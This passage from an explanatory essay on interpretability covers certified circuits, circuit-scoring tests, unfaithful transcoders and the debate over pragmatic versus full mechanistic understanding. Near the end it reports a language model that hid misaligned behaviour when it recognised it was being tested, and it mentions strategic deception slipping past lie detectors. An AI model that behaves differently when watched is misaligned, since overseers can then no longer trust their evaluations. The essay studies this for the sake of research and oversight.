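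The proof doesn't explain the results on shifted images, because it covers one edit to a set of 50 photographs and the shifted datasets replace all of them. It also covers only which components the search selects, not what the circuit does with an image. The high accuracy on these images is an experimental finding, and Anani and colleagues suggest that it comes from dropping components that respond to incidental details, such as the wrist in a photograph of a watch.

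The score has a serious weakness because each circuit is tested only on photographs of its own category. A "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%, and testing it on other animals as well would reveal this. The score also doesn't measure agreement with the full model. On ImageNet-A, the full model is right on 7% of the photographs and the certified circuits on 94%, so they must give different answers on at least 87%, which is a severe failure if the circuits are judged as substitutes for the full model. The ImageNet row also uses the same photographs as the search, and in every row the circuit size is the one that scored best on the test images.

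For language, Anani and colleagues tested circuits in GPT-2 Small on three tasks: naming the recipient in a sentence, a harder version of that task, and completing a year. The components of these circuits are connections between parts of the model. On ordinary prompts, certified and uncertified circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones needed 38% to 75% fewer connections. On prompts with added distractions, accuracy improved most clearly on the harder recipient task, from 85% to 91%. This is a difference of six prompts out of 100, and the settings were chosen for the best score.

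The guarantees for GPT-2 cover 8 to 59 edits rather than one, but most of them use a deletion rate of 99%. The paper describes 100 training prompts for each task, so this rate would leave an average of one prompt per run, and none in about 37% of runs. Unless those runs used a larger set, the votes depend heavily on what the search returns when it has no data.

### What deserves to be called a certificate

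There is a case for reserving the word "certification" for universal claims over bounded domains, such as "no input of this form makes the model produce a forbidden token" or "this edit removes the failure and changes nothing else in the domain". Engineers can prove that a particular routine never writes outside its own memory, even though nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash. Researchers could similarly build up exact guarantees for parts of a model without ever proving that the whole model is safe. A failed attempt at a proof can also produce a counterexample, which refutes the claim and gives developers something specific to fix.

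On this view, a bound on the failure rate is a test result, not a proof, however careful the calculation. The distinction matters most when people look for failures on purpose. A proof that covers an attacker's inputs protects against the attack, but a failure rate of 0.1% on randomly drawn inputs offers little protection because the attacker doesn't draw inputs at random.

The objection is that proofs can cover only domains that are far from ordinary language use. For the bracket program, there are about 60 million ten-token sequences made only of the six round, square and curly brackets. A researcher could prove that the original and changed models agree on these sequences by running both models on all of them, without any theory of linear regions. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of the same length, and a Java function is much longer than ten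 tokens. Proofs over small neighbourhoods of an input work for images but don't help much here, because a slightly altered token vector usually doesn't correspond to any token.

Many important domains and properties also have no formal definition. A proof needs an exact condition for "a customer's question" or "a harmful answer", but any condition a researcher writes will include some wrong cases and miss some right ones. Advocates of formal proofs accept that proofs can't cover everything a language model might be asked. Some propose replacing standard attention with designs that are easier to verify, which would help with future models but not with those already in use.

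Restricting the word "guarantee" to proofs wouldn't prevent misunderstandings. *Certified Circuits* guarantees that a search is stable across every dataset within a few edits of the original, but a reader could easily take this for a guarantee of accuracy. For the bracket program, a researcher could offer both a proof that covers every sequence of ten brackets but no real Java function, and a statistical bound that covers the Java archive but allows some failures.

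## Whether passing the tests makes a component a reliable unit

Suppose the bracket program has passed every test so far. It agrees with its head on fresh Java functions and on deeper nesting, and it does much better than deleting the head. A researcher may now want to treat it as a finished part, to combine with other substitutes or build into a larger explanation of the model. Whether that is justified depends on which of three claims the tests support:

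- *Tested behaviour*: the component behaved as stated on the tested inputs.
- *Reliability*: it will also do so on new inputs, and when other parts of the network have changed.
- *Mechanism*: it carries out the computation attributed to it.

### Same answers, different computation

The bracket program finds the most recent unclosed bracket with a stack, but a head could find it by counting. It could add one for each opening bracket, subtract one for each closing bracket, and attend to the most recent opening bracket that brought the count to its current value. In `print(items[0]`, the count goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, so the head attends to the round bracket, which is also on top of the program's stack. The transformers that Friedman and colleagues trained on bracket languages work roughly this way.

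Counting and keeping a stack pick the same bracket in every possible text. A larger sample, a new programming language, a search for the worst case and a proof covering all strings of brackets would therefore show perfect agreement. The claim that the head keeps a stack is still false if it counts instead.

Editing the count inside the model can distinguish a counting head from a program that reads only the text. If a researcher raises the count by one, the head attends to a different bracket, but the program does not. This difference also affects reliability, because if someone later changes the layer that computes the count, the program stops agreeing with the head, even though the two had agreed on every text before.

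A successful edit such as the numpy and pandas swap also doesn't establish the mechanism, because the edit may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Certified Circuits* doesn't establish it either, because its guarantee covers only which components a search selects.

### Explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general account of this problem. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond.

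In its framework, a researcher chooses three things. The first is a set $\mathcal{E}$ of explanations to consider. The second is a distribution $\mu$ of *queries*, which are questions about the network, such as what it outputs for a text or what it would output if someone forced an internal value to 1. The third is an error measure $D$. If $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to a query $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the explanation's error is

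$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The task is *identifiable* if a single explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the researcher has declared irrelevant. If all the queries are about the head's choice of bracket in ordinary text, the stack and counter explanations both have an error of zero. More texts would make the error estimates more precise, but the two explanations would still be tied.

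In a small example from the paper, interventions do break a tie. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit consists of the nodes that the researcher keeps, with the others set to 0. The table shows each circuit's average error when $X$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Nodes kept | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
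|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, three circuits fit perfectly. Forcing A to 1 makes the full network output 1 whatever the input, but the circuit that keeps only B still copies $X$, so it is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full network under every intervention. Many circuit studies choose the smallest circuit that fits, which here would have ruled out the right answer.

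When at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding queries either shrinks the set of perfect explanations or leaves it unchanged. Choosing which queries to add is harder in a large network than in the example, where the values to force were obvious. Two pathways may differ only in certain contexts, and a researcher may not know which contexts to try.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of ties between explanations. *Underspecification* occurs when the researcher allows explanations so flexible that many fit the data, and the remedy is to allow fewer. *Overdetermination* occurs when the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, as in the example. More varied interventions can help in that case.

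The paper also recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights, to check whether the result depends on training. In one experiment, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the internal vectors of BERT, a language model. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those for 100 copies of the model with randomly reset weights. Much of the signal may come from the words themselves, since even an untrained network's vectors carry some information about them. A similar control for the bracket program would be to write programs for the heads of an untrained model and see whether they fit just as well.

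### Testing the scores on known circuits

A score for circuits should be better for the right circuit than for a wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, checked this on 14 tasks that come with a reference circuit. For four, including naming the recipient in a sentence, earlier researchers had worked out the circuit by hand. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to carry out known computations.

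Each altered circuit was the same size as the reference circuit, but had some of the reference's components replaced with components from outside the reference. The replaced part was either one component or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit. On the recipient task, the reference gave the same answer as the full model 99.0% of the time. With 5% of its 963 connections replaced, average agreement was 94.7%. It fell to 66.2% with 20% replaced and 47.7% with 75% replaced. Replacing a single connection made almost no difference on average, so high agreement doesn't show that every part of a circuit belongs there.

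They then tested a standard score, the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the full model's. They call a pair of circuits *misranked* if the one with the better score reproduces fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. For the year-completion task, they counted valid completions instead of matching answers. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the altered circuits, calculated from the published counts.

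| Values given to everything outside the circuit | Hand-studied circuits | With a loss of 5 points or more | InterpBench circuits | With a loss of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 5.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Average | 15.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Zero-ablation could rank altered circuits above the reference. On one InterpBench task, it misranked 71.7% of the comparisons with the reference, and choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those cases would have lowered agreement by an average of 61 percentage points.

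Values from another prompt give the best results, but the comparison favours them because Geng and colleagues always used values from other prompts to measure agreement on new prompts. The first row therefore uses the same intervention for the score and the check. Many of the reversals in that row are also small. On the hand-studied tasks, the median loss was one percentage point, or three of 300 test runs when each prompt has one answer. Some reversals may be due to sampling noise, or may arise because KL divergence measures the whole distribution and agreement measures only the chosen answer.

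The problem also affects circuits found by automated search methods. On the hand-studied tasks, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs from the four methods tested, even with values from another prompt. The average loss was 0.9 to 2.0 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to *context distortion*. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and two circuits can respond differently to that change. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals around each circuit. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, corrected the ranking on new prompts as well as on those used in the search. The search tried up to 50 sets per pair, so it would help to know how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking.

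Geng and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score on these tests would not establish the mechanism, because agreement with the model's answers is a measure of behaviour. The hand-studied circuits are also an imperfect standard. On the task of predicting a parameter name, the hand-studied circuit reproduced only 34.0% of the model's answers, while circuits from one search method averaged 37.2%.

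### Transcoders that take another route

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output by a different computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list in different ways. Its example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list as $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. A transcoder trained on random lists learned essentially these two features for each number.

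In a second version, 5% of the training inputs were the same list $p$, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder then also learned a feature that is active on $p$ and outputs $p$, although the layer itself processes $p$ like any other input. The penalty on active features encourages this, because the transcoder can now output $p$ with one active feature instead of three.

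Suppose such a feature outputs $p\cdot\max(0,\,x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$. On $p$, it correctly outputs $(1,1,1)$ in the first three places. If $x_3$ falls to 0.5, the layer returns $(1,1,0.5)$, but the feature by itself gives $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ because each of these outputs depends on all three inputs. Olah found that training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output removed the memorised feature, though it slightly distorted others. He presents these results as preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be the right goal in real models.

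An ordinary transcoder has limited freedom to take another route, because it has to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's input. A cross-layer transcoder has more, because its early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the consequence in a network built by hand. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and its output should be positive only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons:

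$$\begin{aligned}e&=\max(0,a-b-1), & f&=\max(0,b-a-1),\\ g&=\max(0,c-d-1), & h&=\max(0,d-c-1).\end{aligned}$$

The second layer combines $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ into $i=\max(0,\,e+f+g+h-1)$. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features were active. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly.

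The training penalty favours this shortcut because an active feature adds little to the penalty by writing to further layers, while a new feature in a later layer adds more. In one common version, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. Writing equally strongly to four layers then incurs twice the penalty of writing to one, rather than four times.

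One reader responded to this result by suggesting that the researchers test the transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1. The reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two correct ways of multiplying, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school, give the same answer for every pair of numbers. Agreement on new inputs therefore can't show that two systems use the same steps.

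A simplified version of the shortcut illustrates both points. It computes the output in one step:

$$i'=\sum_{s,t\in\{1,-1\}}\max\bigl(0,\;s(a-b)+t(c-d)-3\bigr).$$

This shortcut equals $i$ on all 16 original inputs and whenever the four inputs lie between −1 and 1. Outside that range it can fail. For $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0. The two also respond differently to edits. With $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, forcing $e$ to zero changes the network's output from 1 to 0 but leaves the shortcut's at 1. The shortcut is therefore safe for predicting outputs when the inputs lie between −1 and 1, but not for editing an intermediate result or finding out whether the network computes one.

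The evidence from real language models is less direct. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits from a cross-layer transcoder drew nearly all their contributions from the first two layers, while those from single-layer transcoders drew them fairly evenly across layers. When the model continued a well-known software licence, the cross-layer circuit suggested that it relied purely on memorisation, while the single-layer circuit suggested that it used general grammar with a memorised correction. Nobody knows which account is right for this model, so the disagreement shows only that at least one is misleading.

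### Predicting behaviour without finding its cause

A feature of a network can predict the network's behaviour on new inputs without causing that behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore answer correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The test strings had equal numbers of each parenthesis in an invalid order, such as `())(`, where the two rules give different answers.

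All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind, but on the test strings some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A small third group seemed to look only at the first symbol, a rule that would have failed on many familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that this rule remains from early in training, and that the network suppresses it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, a component with no detectable effect in ordinary tests can still determine the answer on unfamiliar inputs.

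They then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention patterns on familiar strings alone. In some models, a head's attention separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings.

To find out whether these heads caused the behaviour, they made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. The result depended on the type of head:

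- *Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to positions where the nesting has gone wrong. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less well after the ablation, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply it.
- *Sign-matching heads* attend to such positions only if the string also ends with too many closing parentheses, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule better after the ablation.

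The presence of a sign-matching head therefore predicts that a model will follow a rule, even though the head works against that rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the head may be a by-product of learning the rule, or that it malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same result. In a second experiment, 79 models turned English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would follow on new sentences, but ablating the heads that showed this pattern left the behaviour essentially unchanged.

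These results support a claim about reliability without explaining the mechanism. However, the prediction depends on a correlation across many trained models, and a researcher studying a single large language model usually doesn't have many models to compare.

### Backups and units that depend on the data

A backup can hide what a component does in two ways. Both components may be active all along, like nodes A and B in the small example, or one may change its output only after the other is removed, which researchers call *self-repair*. A researcher can tell these apart by ablating one component while holding the others at the values they had before. If the ablation causes damage only when the others are held fixed, they had been compensating. In either case, a backup that makes a wrong program look harmless may fail on an unfamiliar input.

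The parenthesis experiments suggest that this danger is real. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings and become unreliable on others. If they are right, an ablation that does no harm on familiar inputs is weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

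The units can also depend on the data used to define them. Li and colleagues identified sign-matching heads on familiar strings, but a quarter of those heads consistently attended to violations on the test strings, so the label fitted them only on the familiar strings. Olah's memorised feature exists only because the training data repeated one list.

A researcher can check whether a transcoder's features depend on the dataset it was fitted to by fitting it again to a different dataset and seeing whether the same features return. A feature that disappears probably came from the first dataset, but a feature may return without being part of the model's computation. For example, if both datasets repeat the same list, a feature that memorises the list will probably appear both times.

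### Is a record of reliability enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a component has to be mechanistically correct to be useful. The pragmatic view is that partial understanding can be enough if it works on a relevant task. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a team there gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk about the team's work, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

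Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal vectors, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers only partly understood the model, and the most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts.

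This example still needs the same kind of specificity test as an edit. Subtracting the direction might cause misaligned behaviour in some other way, rather than revealing what the model would do when it doesn't recognise a test. Google DeepMind says that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty. It also warns that a method can overfit to its proxy task. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

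The pragmatic position implies that a measured failure rate on a named domain is enough to justify using the bracket program in that domain. Engineers use many parts this way, with a stated tolerance and limits on operating conditions. The measured failure rate can be sound even if the head counts brackets and the program uses a stack.

The ambitious view is that this record isn't enough when people need to trust a component on inputs unlike those tested. Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it easier to work out what is really happening in a model. Olah's reason is that two mechanisms that agree on the training distribution may generalise differently outside it, which applies directly to substitutes. The hand-built network with the shortcut is a small example, since only someone who knew the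 steps could have predicted its output for $a=2$.

An explanation that correctly describes a network's behaviour on familiar inputs may still not predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. For the models that judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol, the explanation would have needed to include the suppressed rule as well as the one in use. This moves the ambitious programme closer to having to understand nearly everything in the network, which Google DeepMind considers far out of reach. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even researchers who believe a network implements one true algorithm need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

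*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side is partly right. How much evidence a substitute needs can depend on its intended use. A measured failure rate is enough for a company that only wants to predict closing brackets in its own code. A researcher can't use that rate to predict what the model will do after someone edits the layer that computes nesting depth, because the result depends on whether the head uses the depth count.
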